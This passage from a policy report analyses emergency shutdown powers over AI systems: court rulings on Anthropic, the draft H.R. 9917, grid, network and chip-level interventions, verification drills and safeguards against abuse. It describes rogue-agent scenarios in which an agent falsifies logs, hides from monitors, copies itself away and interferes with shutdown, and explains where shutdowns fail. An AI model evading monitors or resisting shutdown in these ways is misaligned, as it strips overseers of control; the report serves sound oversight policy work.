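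On September 25, the Washington court upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. He accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

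The evidence for this fear was mixed. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the military's version of Claude, after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges relied instead on the company's control over training and its theoretical ability to send updates. They also cited occasions when Claude refused the government's requests, though Anthropic later resolved those problems.

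Another part of the case came from a conversation in which an Anthropic executive raised concerns about the use of Claude in a military mission abroad. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes the ruling on doubts about whether the company would "cause their software to stop working".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. Her point is strong because the Pentagon knew about the limits and could have bought another model. The majority's best answer is that losing a tool in the middle of an operation is just as dangerous for a commander when the supplier gives an honest reason.

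The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes and Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work, but the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling was still in force in mid-November.

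### When the state is a customer

H.R. 9917 would require companies to keep the ability to suspend accounts, which is the ability the Pentagon fears, and some of those accounts could belong to the military. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reads the decision as covering any supplier that could deny or limit a function the government needs, even an American one without hostile intentions. On that reading, almost every hosted AI model would be a supply-chain risk.

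A court would probably want more evidence than a supplier's ability to stop a service. The majority also relied on the contract dispute and Claude's past refusals, which most suppliers would not have on their record. But the ruling gives other companies a reason to say less, because Katsas used Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude as evidence against it. A supplier might respond by keeping its restrictions vague or dropping them, whereas officials deciding whether to shut down a public model would want the developer to explain openly what its model will refuse to do.

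The Pentagon could protect itself by running a fixed copy of a model on its own machines and refusing updates it had not checked. A shutdown order to the developer would not turn off that copy, so the military would have to do it. That may be acceptable if criminals are misusing the model, since the military's copy is not the problem. It would be dangerous if the fault were in the weights, because the military's copy would have the same fault. H.R. 9917 would not require the Homeland Security Secretary to consult the Defense Secretary before issuing an order, even though the Defense Secretary might depend on the model in a war.

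Foreign governments are more exposed than the Pentagon to losing access to a model, because either the company or Washington could cut them off. In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology, according to a Reuters report mentioned in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). That became harder in September, when the Pentagon persuaded a court that depending on an American AI company could be a security risk even for the American military.

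## Would a shutdown order actually stop an AI system?

An order would almost certainly stop a model that runs only on machines its developer and a few cloud hosts control. The June order took two models offline in less than five hours, with very little warning. An order would be much less reliable against an agent running on other people's machines, and it could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

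In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, who thinks cutting off a system locally is probably "technically trivial" because somebody only has to unplug a cable. He thinks a worldwide shutdown would be almost impossible, but that local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. Officials would still need to know which equipment to disconnect.

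### Where officials could intervene

Feldgoise and colleagues sort the possible interventions into levels, from the chips and buildings that run a model to the software and networks that let it act. Each level offers narrow and broad measures. For example, a network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections among many. The speeds below are rough estimates for companies that are willing to act and have prepared.

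| Level | Who can act | Likely speed | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Developer or cloud host | Minutes | The customer's legitimate work |
| API or app | Developer, and every host that sells access | Minutes to hours | Every product that relies on the API |
| Model | Developer and hosts | Hours or less | All the model's users, and any other product with the same weights |
| Network | Hosts, network operators, internet exchanges | Minutes for one address, much longer for every route into a building | Anything else that uses the connection |
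| Data centre | The operator | Minutes to hours | Every other customer in the building |
| Chip | Whoever runs the machine | Seconds to minutes | Other work on the same chip |
| Electricity | Utility or grid operator | Seconds, once somebody has the authority | Everything in the building that has no backup power |

Organisations can also stop the AI agents they use. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the software firm MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The switch then blocks the passwords and digital keys the agent needs to get into other systems. MuleSoft promises that this works even if the agent tries to evade it, but the product can presumably block only the credentials it has a record of.

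A shutdown order will not stop an AI system if it goes to a company that does not control the system. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore want officials to identify the source of an incident and the least disruptive way to stop it. Officials also need to know who controls that measure, how to contact them, and how to check whether it worked.

### Cutting the electricity

Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an AI system fast enough. They describe six escalating responses. The developer or the company using the system monitors it, then disconnects it and cancels its credentials. If that fails, the developer shuts down the model, or the data centre's operator shuts down the facility. The government can then try to compel network companies to cut the connections and, finally, have the electricity cut. They put electricity last because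 it is the least precise and most expensive measure.

The main scenario is a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable machines. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model's weights, trains the model further for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, where several companies keep their machines. The licence restricts what the firm may build but gives the developer no way to switch the agent off.

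Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials under the firm's own billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It extracts payments that look like consulting fees, and it sends the firm false logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong.

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power on site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Running a model takes much less computing than training one, so the machines could be in a small building that nobody is monitoring. The AI agent might also be able to use computers outside American jurisdiction.

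Cutting off a data centre's grid power may not shut it down, because data centres have generators and batteries to keep them running through a power cut. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, has had several such events. In July 2026 a fault on a transmission line in Ashburn made data centres switch to backup power, and demand on the grid fell almost at once by more than 3 gigawatts, according to pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026). That is roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors.

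bobgottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* describes a substation fire in the same county that left data centres on backup power for several days in the summer of 2025. An AI agent in one of those buildings could have kept working throughout. Officials could try to stop fuel deliveries to the generators, but they would still have to wait for the tanks to run dry.

The federal government already has an emergency procedure for taking data centres off the grid, but it is meant to prevent blackouts. When electricity is short, the Energy Department lets grid operators push data centres onto their own generators. It did this six times between May and July 2026 for PJM, the grid operator whose region includes Virginia, according to Spotlight PA (2026). *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reported another such order in October. The computers keep running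 under these orders, whereas officials would want them to stop in a loss of control.

Contracts with utilities have the same limitation. A 25-year agreement will let Georgia Power reduce supply to a planned OpenAI campus by up to 1,000 of its 3,200 megawatts when demand is high, according to NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026). The remaining 2,200 megawatts would be more than enough to run a model. Some new data centres will hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 planned projects that would generate most of their own power, with a combined capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts.

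Electricity law does not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. Officials could go to court, but Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that a case could take long enough for the AI agent to copy itself elsewhere.

Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. Their finding matters most for emergencies like the one in their scenario, which need a fast response but are not so extreme that everyone would ignore the law. In such a case, the data centre's operator would be a much better target for an order than the utility, because the operator can turn off the generators too.

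Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals neglect how anyone would carry out a shutdown, and H.R. 9917 has this problem. A mid-sized firm would probably fall below the bill's $500 million revenue threshold, and the data centre only rents out space. The developer might well be covered but would have no control over the agent. The Secretary of Homeland Security could therefore be certain of the danger and still have nobody to send a useful order to. Sobel's proposed British power would fit this scenario better because it applies to data centres directly.

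### When customers misuse a hosted model

The easiest case is one in which criminals use a hosted model to break into hospital networks, because the developer and its hosts can cut the criminals off without finding their computers. Officials would first need evidence linking the attacks to a particular model, such as the times of the break-ins, which the developer could compare with its own records.

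The developer or host could then suspend the accounts involved. If the criminals opened new ones, it could block requests that fit the same pattern, or disable the hacking capability for everyone. Feldgoise and colleagues also mention blocking internet addresses and harnesses, the programs that connect a model to tools and let it work through a long task. Blocking addresses is quick, but the criminals can get around it with a VPN. Officials should need to suspend the whole model only if these measures fail or if the danger is too great to try them first.

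If the requests come through another company's product, closing that company's account would cut off thousands of innocent customers. It would be better to ask the company to find the criminals among its own users.

Before ordering a full shutdown of a model that criminals are using for attacks, officials should check whether the criminals could switch to a competitor's model. A shutdown is more likely to stop the attacks if the model they are using has abilities that few other models have.

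### When an agent is on other people's machines

An agent can break into a thousand computers while the model that directs it still runs in its developer's data centre. In that case, the developer can disable the agent everywhere by stopping inference, because the program on each computer will no longer receive instructions. The owners of those computers would still have to remove any malicious software and change stolen passwords.

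If the agent has its own copy of the weights, as in the scenario from Colgan and colleagues, the developer may be unable to shut it down. Officials therefore have to find out where the model is running before they can decide who should receive the order.

If the agent ran on a private copy of the model, investigators would have to trace the attacks back from the victims to the machines running it. They would need to identify the companies that own the buildings and network connections, and list as many of the agent's credentials as possible. The firm's own logs might be false, so investigators would do better to start with billing and traffic records from the data centre or network operator, which the agent would find harder to alter.

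The companies would then have to act together. If one cancelled a password on Monday and another disconnected the machines on Tuesday, the agent could move in between. Disconnecting the machines from the network before turning them off would stop the agent from copying itself out and might preserve evidence. But as Colgan and colleagues point out, any route the network companies missed would be a problem.

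Stopping an AI agent is harder when it runs on compromised machines, because those machines belong to victims. If an agent is running on a hospital's servers, cutting the hospital off may do more immediate harm than the agent would. The hospital would need time to move patients' records and equipment to a backup, and the agent could also use that time to act.

Even a fully effective shutdown order would come too late if nobody noticed the agent. OpenAI did not detect the Hugging Face attack of July 11–13 until July 19, according to andmagazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*. In a TechRadar opinion article, *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software firm ThoughtSpot argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented this year's incidents, and that knowing which credentials and network paths an agent could reach would have been more useful.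 The executive is right about prevention, but a shutdown power could still limit the damage once somebody had noticed the attack.

Detection is improving but far from reliable. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, describes a test of the company's monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of the attacks in every run and caught only eight every time. These attacks were specially designed, so an ordinary misbehaving agent might be easier to spot. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

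Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable agent could cause several failures at once. It might deceive the people who would order a shutdown, or take over the computers that would carry it out. They acknowledge that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can move to new machines faster than anyone can find it and issue an order. Vermeer has explored a much more speculative answer, "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue one. These agents might themselves have to enter other people's computers, so they could easily make the problem worse.

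### When people already have the weights

A shutdown order is least effective against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, a point adakonig makes in *The Wrong Lever*. Orders to the developer and cloud hosts would make the model harder for new users to get, but would not stop someone already misusing a saved copy.

Officials first need to know how large the model is. A small model can run on a laptop, which they would have to find. A very large one needs a group of specialised chips, which most people have to rent from a cloud host, and the host could suspend the customer. However, the host may not be able to see which model a customer is running, so officials would usually have to give it an account name or an internet address. The case then becomes much like an ordinary cybercrime investigation, in which police seize machines and victims fix the weakness that let the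 attacker in.

Helen Toner, who runs the Georgetown center where Feldgoise and colleagues work, warned in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that AI systems can run on computers outside American jurisdiction. She expects emergency shutdowns at different levels to help with some problems but not all. For open-weight models, spending money on defending hospitals and power stations will probably achieve more than spending it on a kill switch.

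### Chips that need permission to run

Controls built into AI chips might work even on machines that nobody can find. In 2024 the Center for New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed that AI chips should work only with a valid operating licence. Data centres would have to renew their licence keys periodically to keep the chips unlocked, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024).

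A chip could be built to check for a licence with a digital signature that only the licensing authority can produce. If the authority does not renew the licence before it expires, the chip stops or slows down until it gets a new one. If a government agency issued the licences, it would operate this control itself.

Choosing the length of the licence is difficult. If an emergency began at a random moment, a 30-day licence would have an average of 15 days left, far too long for an escaped agent. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each chip could need a message from the authorities every minute. That would stop a system quickly, but if the authorities' own servers failed for a few minutes, every data centre that depended on them would also stop.

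A licence is also an imprecise way to stop a system. The authority has to know which chips the dangerous system is using, or else stop many unrelated ones. Stopping a chip also stops everything else running on it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists other controls data centres could use alongside chip kill switches, such as limits on the connections between chips and ways of classifying their work. Reliable classification would let officials be more selective, but they would need to trust it in an emergency.

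The technology is not ready for this use. Versions of it already exist, but according to Axios, CNAS thinks they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Securing a chip against its owner is harder than keeping out a remote hacker, because the owner has physical access and can spend months attacking it. In December 2024, CNAS (2024) recommended more government funding for hardware security research and cited the Clipper Chip as a warning. Nvidia cited it as a warning too the next year.

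Nvidia's objection that hackers could attack a built-in switch also applies to the licensing authority. Attackers could steal its signing key to keep forbidden chips running, or block its messages to turn off lawful ones.

Even a secure design would take years to have an effect, because data centres would have to replace chips that lack the necessary hardware. CNAS says the countries with access to the most advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips had the controls. Otherwise, anyone planning to misuse a model would buy chips without them. The Center for Data Innovation, which opposes kill switches, considers a "fixed set" rule much less controversial. The rule would stop people from combining chips from many small devices, such as games consoles, into a supercomputer, but it would not switch off a system that was already running.

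### Checking that a system has stopped

When a company reports that it has shut down a model, officials can partly check the claim by sending requests through the company's app, its API and every cloud host, using accounts in several countries, to see whether they get a response. This would reveal a host that had not received the shutdown instruction, but not a copy that the company was still running internally, and models can escape from internal tests.

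To find internal copies, inspectors would need a list of every machine that holds the weights. They could check it against the hosts' billing records and measurements of network traffic and electricity use. If a group of machines' power use drops from full to almost zero, the group is no longer running a frontier model. A building's total electricity use is much weaker evidence, because other customers' machines may still be running.

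Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so officials checking that a model is off should prefer evidence it cannot alter, such as readings from a separate power meter. Nobody can prove that no copy of the model exists elsewhere. A frontier model's weights are a very large file, so investigators could look for unusually large transfers out of the data centre, but they might miss a transfer spread over several weeks.

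H.R. 9917 would let CISA inspect a company's premises, but inspectors new to the system would have trouble knowing where to look. According to CalMatters, California's expert panel recommends that the state license independent auditors and consider choosing the auditor for each evaluation instead of letting the developer hire one. Rif Saurous of METR told state senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. An auditor who depends on a developer for future work might be too willing to accept a staged demonstration.

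An unannounced drill would be harder to stage. Officials could send a test order for a model that few people use, or for one region, and measure how long the model keeps answering requests. The cloud hosts would have to take part. The drill might show that a phone number was out of date, or that nobody on duty at the host had permission to act. It might also reveal software that restarts the model automatically, since engineers design online services to recover when a machine fails. Customers could also find out whether their backups work.

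In a 2026 survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software firm Kiteworks, 79% said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, ITPro reports. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The firm sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming results, and the survey does not measure how well frontier developers would do. But in an attack like the one Colgan and colleagues describe, ordinary organisations would have to carry out much of the shutdown.

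Drills would also make companies less reluctant to use their switches. Vermeer thinks that even a company with a simple, working switch has little incentive to use it, because a shutdown is expensive and helps its competitors. Staff who have turned a model off and brought it back several times would at least know how much a shutdown costs, and could decide faster whether to shut a model down when an alarm might be real.

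## What are the risks of abuse and error, and which safeguards address them?

The main argument for letting officials order a shutdown is that companies are reluctant to shut down their own models. A company loses revenue as soon as it turns a model off, while most of the harm from leaving it on falls on other people. Its engineers may also believe they are about to regain control.

An hour's delay in shutting down an AI service can matter. According to Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face executed tens of thousands of actions and shared exploits with one another. He also mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. No official could have acted fast enough to save that database, so the argument for fast shutdowns applies mainly to attacks that continue for hours or days.

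Without a statute, officials have to improvise. Lieu says that in June they had no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." He points out that federal agencies can already take contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars off the market. They do so under statutes that define a dangerous product, which is a good reason for Congress to define a dangerous model. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens if Congress does not act.

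Lieu also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Voters might feel differently about letting the Homeland Security Secretary decide when to shut those systems down. Klaassen and Frazier cite another poll, in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Klaassen and Frazier also find it "dangerously unclear" when a shutdown would be justified.

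### Political misuse

Adam Thierer, a technology policy fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, fears that officials would abuse the power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls a mandated switch over any information system "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused".

The Pentagon dispute gives him some evidence. The New Republic's *Who's Deciding Where the Bombs Drop in Iran?* recounts that the day after Amodei publicly refused the military's terms, President Trump called the people at Anthropic "leftwing nut jobs" while ordering agencies to drop the company's technology. H.R. 9917 would not have let the Secretary shut Claude down over a contract dispute. But a Secretary who wanted an excuse could have looked for a trivial action that Claude had hidden from its monitors, which the draft would arguably count as an incident.

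Supporters can reply that officials already have vaguer powers and that a statute would at least give judges a standard to apply, but this argument works only if the statute replaces those powers. H.R. 9917 would leave export controls unchanged, so officials could still send another letter like Lutnick's. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only way to take an American company's model away from American customers.

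### The record of internet shutdowns

Many governments already use a similar power to cut off the internet. *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*, by the digital rights group Access Now, counts 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 shutdowns in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The count includes blocks on particular platforms as well as complete blackouts. The number of countries was 28 in 2016, according to The Wire (2026). Seven countries joined the list for the first time in 2025, including Lithuania, Panama and the United States.

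Governments often justify internet shutdowns as a way to keep the peace, protect security, fight fake news or prevent cheating in exams, according to the Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* (2026). Russia has cited drone threats, according to Access Now's (2026) summary for Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Some of these reasons are serious, but the exam shutdowns show that officials will extend a power to much less serious problems once using it becomes routine.

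Some governments use internet shutdowns to hide or support violence. Armed conflict accounted for 125 of the 2025 shutdowns, and at least 70 coincided with grave abuses such as murder, torture or apparent war crimes, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns*. The Wire reports that 75 of the 2025 shutdowns, in 33 countries, continued into 2026.

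Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* estimates that shutdowns cost the world economy $19.7 billion that year, 156% more than in 2024. It counts 212 major outages in 28 countries, lasting about 120,000 hours in total. The cost estimate depends heavily on a few large economies. In 2022, Russia alone accounted for about $21.6 billion of an estimated $24.6 billion, according to Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026). The number of shutdowns is also uncertain. The Internet Society counted only 69, in eight countries, in the year or so to late October 2026. The two counts use different periods and definitions, but the size of the gap suggests that any cost estimate is rough.

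This record is useful evidence about the incentives officials would have when deciding whether to shut down an AI service. An official who orders a shutdown rarely faces consequences for it, can nearly always claim a security reason, and may find it safer to leave the order in place than to lift it too early.

The shutdown record is much weaker evidence of how often American officials would abuse a power over AI. Myanmar, under military rule, accounted for at least 95 of the 313 shutdowns. An American AI company could go to court, as TikTok and users of WeChat successfully did in 2020. The count also covers only shutdowns that happened, so it doesn't show how many governments have the power but don't use it.

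The effects also differ. An internet blackout stops people from talking to one another and can hide what soldiers are doing to them. Turning off one AI model does neither, and most customers can switch to a competitor. The Internet Society finds no evidence that internet shutdowns achieve their goals, whereas turning off a hosted model does at least stop that model. An order for every chatbot to stop discussing an election would be much more like an internet blackout.

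### Mistaken shutdowns

Even an honest official will sometimes shut down a model that would have done no harm. A calculation with invented numbers helps show when that risk is reasonable.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model will cause $10 billion in harm, and that a shutdown would halve that chance. The expected harm is $200 million without the order and $100 million with it, so the expected benefit is $100 million. If the outage costs $30 million a day, the benefit justifies about three days. Changing one number at a time gives very different answers:

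| Assumption changed | Expected benefit | Longest outage it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | 3.3 days |
| The chance of harm is 0.2% | $10 million | 8 hours |
| The order removes only a tenth of the risk, because attackers can use other models | $20 million | 16 hours |
| The harm would be $100 billion | $1 billion | 33 days |
| The outage costs $137 million a day, the daily revenue of a firm that earns $50 billion a year | $100 million | 17.5 hours |

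The calculation assumes that a short outage is enough to halve the risk. If the company needed two weeks to fix the problem, the outage would cost $420 million and the order would not be worthwhile. At $30 million a day, the nineteen days between Lutnick's letter and the start of Fable 5's return would have cost $570 million. If attackers could get the same help from other models, as Anthropic's tests indicated, the shutdown is unlikely to have produced a benefit of that size.

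People should not judge an order only by what happens afterwards. Out of 100 orders like the one in the example, 98 would interrupt a model that was never going to cause the harm, one would prevent a disaster, and one would fail to prevent it. All 100 could be reasonable if they were short, but the public would see 98 false alarms, and officials might become too reluctant to act.

Nobody could do this calculation so precisely for a real order. In an emergency, officials might not know whether the chance of a catastrophe was 2% or 0.2%, and many people would refuse to put a price on deaths. The calculation is most useful for identifying which fact matters most. Often that will be whether the order would remove much of the risk. Outside experts can check this more easily than they can predict a catastrophe.

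### Hospitals, banks and power grids

A shutdown could itself cause serious harm if a hospital or utility depended on the model. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt workflows "overnight". The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* raises concerns about banking, electricity and water systems, where AI agents are becoming common.

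Hosted services also fail for ordinary technical reasons, so a hospital that could not cope with an outage would be in danger even if no official could order a shutdown. But an ordered shutdown may last for weeks, whereas engineers normally repair a broken service as fast as they can. It could also affect several products at once if they shared the same weights. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says small organisations are at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models.

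### A switch that attackers could use

The CyberScoop article calls a mandatory switch a backdoor and compares it to the Clipper Chip, as Nvidia did when it argued against switches in its own products. The article concedes that the two differ. The Clipper Chip's flaw threatened the secrecy of people's messages, while an attacker who controlled an AI switch could stop a service from working. Such a shutdown is still dangerous, but unlike a loss of secrecy, it can be reversed, because the company can turn its model back on.

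The word "backdoor" also fits H.R. 9917 poorly, because the bill would not give officials access to a company's systems. The company can already turn off its own model, and a hacker who took over its administrators' accounts could probably do so today.

The bill would create two new risks. Somebody could forge an order, and a company facing fines of $20 million a day might comply before checking that it was real. Companies might also set up a single command to shut down their service quickly on all their cloud hosts, which would be a more valuable target for hackers than several slower commands. A verification procedure like the one for mobile phone shutdowns would deal with forged orders. Requiring two employees to approve a full shutdown would make hacking harder, but would delay the shutdown by a few minutes.

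A government-operated control would be considerably more dangerous, because attackers could then reach the model through the government's computers as well as the company's.

The article also expects foreign governments to avoid American AI agents if American companies must keep the ability to shut them down remotely. The June order has already given those governments a reason to do so. A law that limited shutdowns to defined emergencies might reassure them somewhat, though it would have to apply to export controls too.

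### A false baseline of safety

Thierer also worries that companies would do what the law required and then stop trying to be safer than their competitors, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". The same objection applies to any minimum standard, including those for brakes and fire exits, and most people would still rather have the minimum. But it has some merit against H.R. 9917, because a company could comply with an untested switch and then advertise its model as safe.

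Regular drills would make the baseline more accurate. Congress could also specify that complying with the Act is no defence if a company's carelessness hurts somebody. The CyberScoop article recommends mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules over a kill switch. These are good ideas, but they mostly work before an accident or long after it, so they complement a shutdown power more than they replace it.

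Thierer cites commercial drones as an example of overregulation, arguing that American rules delayed them with years of approvals while China took over the market. This is a better argument against licensing every model before release than against a shutdown power, which makes nobody wait for approval. A company that hosts its own model also already has most of the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown. Thierer is right that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so a badly used shutdown power could send customers to Chinese competitors.

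Others expect the power to help business. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will "ship faster" and win customers in riskier markets. Barlet thinks uncertainty often slows adoption more than regulation does. Several people who make this argument sell security products, and nobody has much evidence either way yet.

### Eight safeguards

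| Safeguard | June directive | H.R. 9917 | California plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | No | Partly; some incidents need not involve harm | Yes, though officials must judge what counts as a "serious risk" |
| Graduated measures | No | The order must be proportionate, but preparing for smaller steps is optional | Yes, officials must choose the least restrictive measure that works |
| Time limit | No | No | No fixed limit, but officials must lift the order when the danger passes |
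| Fast court review | No special procedure | Direct appeal, with no deadline for a ruling | A judge can suspend the order while the case continues |
| Reporting | No | To Congress, with no deadline | A state investigation after every order |
| Independent technical advice | No | No, only consultation with other federal officials | Independent tests beforehand |
| Continuity plans | No | The Secretary must consider backups | Not among the main recommendations |
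| Compensation | No | No | Not among the main recommendations |

A narrow trigger does the most to prevent political misuse, because an official has to point to a particular kind of danger. The proposals differ in how severe that danger must be. California law already defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to CalMatters, while the US House of Representatives draft sets the threshold at 10 deaths or $100 million. If California's new bills keep the existing definition, state officials would need to foresee a much larger disaster than the Secretary would, but they could act before it happened.

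Officials should also have to show that the model adds to the danger and treat equally capable models alike, as Anthropic proposes. A narrow trigger may miss a danger nobody has thought of, so Congress could allow a very short order on weaker evidence and require stronger evidence to extend it.

Graduated measures reduce the harm from a mistake, often greatly. In the illustrative example, suppose that disabling the model's hacking capability would bring $80 million of the $100 million benefit and cost only $2 million a day. Shutting down the rest of the model would then add $20 million of benefit but cost another $28 million a day, so it would not be worth doing for even one day. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that California's plan describes a multi-layered system of interventions rather than an on-off switch. H.R. 9917 should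 likewise require companies to prepare measures short of a full shutdown.

A time limit is the most important safeguard missing from H.R. 9917. California's rule that officials must lift an order once the danger has passed helps, but the officials decide when that is. An order that expired after a few days would force them to produce new evidence or let the model return. They might issue the same order again, so the law should require a judge's approval for any extension.

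Requiring the government to get a judge's permission to continue a long shutdown would also fix a weakness in court review. Under H.R. 9917, the company has to start the case, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may decide not to. Anthropic did not sue over the June order. With the requirement, every long shutdown would get a hearing, even when the company was afraid to ask for one. Judges tend to defer to officials on national security, so a hearing would achieve more if the judge also had independent technical evidence.

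The two officials the Secretary would have to consult are political appointees who serve the same president. A small standing panel of outside experts could have checked Amazon's finding in June by giving the same tasks to other models, as Anthropic did. The panel should not have a veto, because agents might be attacking hospitals while officials waited for its members to meet. It could give its opinion within a day, and officials who disagreed would have to explain why in writing. Some members might come from California's licensed auditors, if those auditors did not depend on the companies for work.

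Reporting does little to stop a bad order, but it can make the next one less likely. The report to Congress in H.R. 9917 should have a deadline of about a week, like the one in Sobel's British proposal, and a public version that gives the evidence, the cost and the date service returns. Outside groups have to compile their own records of internet shutdowns, which is partly why their counts disagree. Officials also need reports from inside the companies. California's panel would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may be freer to speak than current staff.

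Continuity plans protect people who had no part in the danger that led to a shutdown. ITPro's experts advise organisations to list where they use AI models, which providers they rely on and what they would do without them. Governments could require such plans from hospitals and utilities, and require developers to keep an older model available to them. Governments could also exempt selected organisations from a shutdown order, as Lutnick did on June 26. An exemption is reasonable if the problem is criminals misusing the model, but if the model itself has become dangerous, a hospital may be the worst place to keep it running.

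Compensation would make officials consider the costs of a shutdown that otherwise fall on other people. The Constitution probably does not require it, but Congress could offer it. Paying for every order that turned out to be unnecessary would be a mistake, because officials might then hesitate in a real emergency. Even well-judged orders will usually look unnecessary afterwards. Paying a company whose carelessness caused the danger would be worse. A court could instead award compensation when officials lacked adequate evidence when they issued the order. Customers would then bear their own losses from an order that was reasonable but mistaken, which is another reason to keep such orders short.
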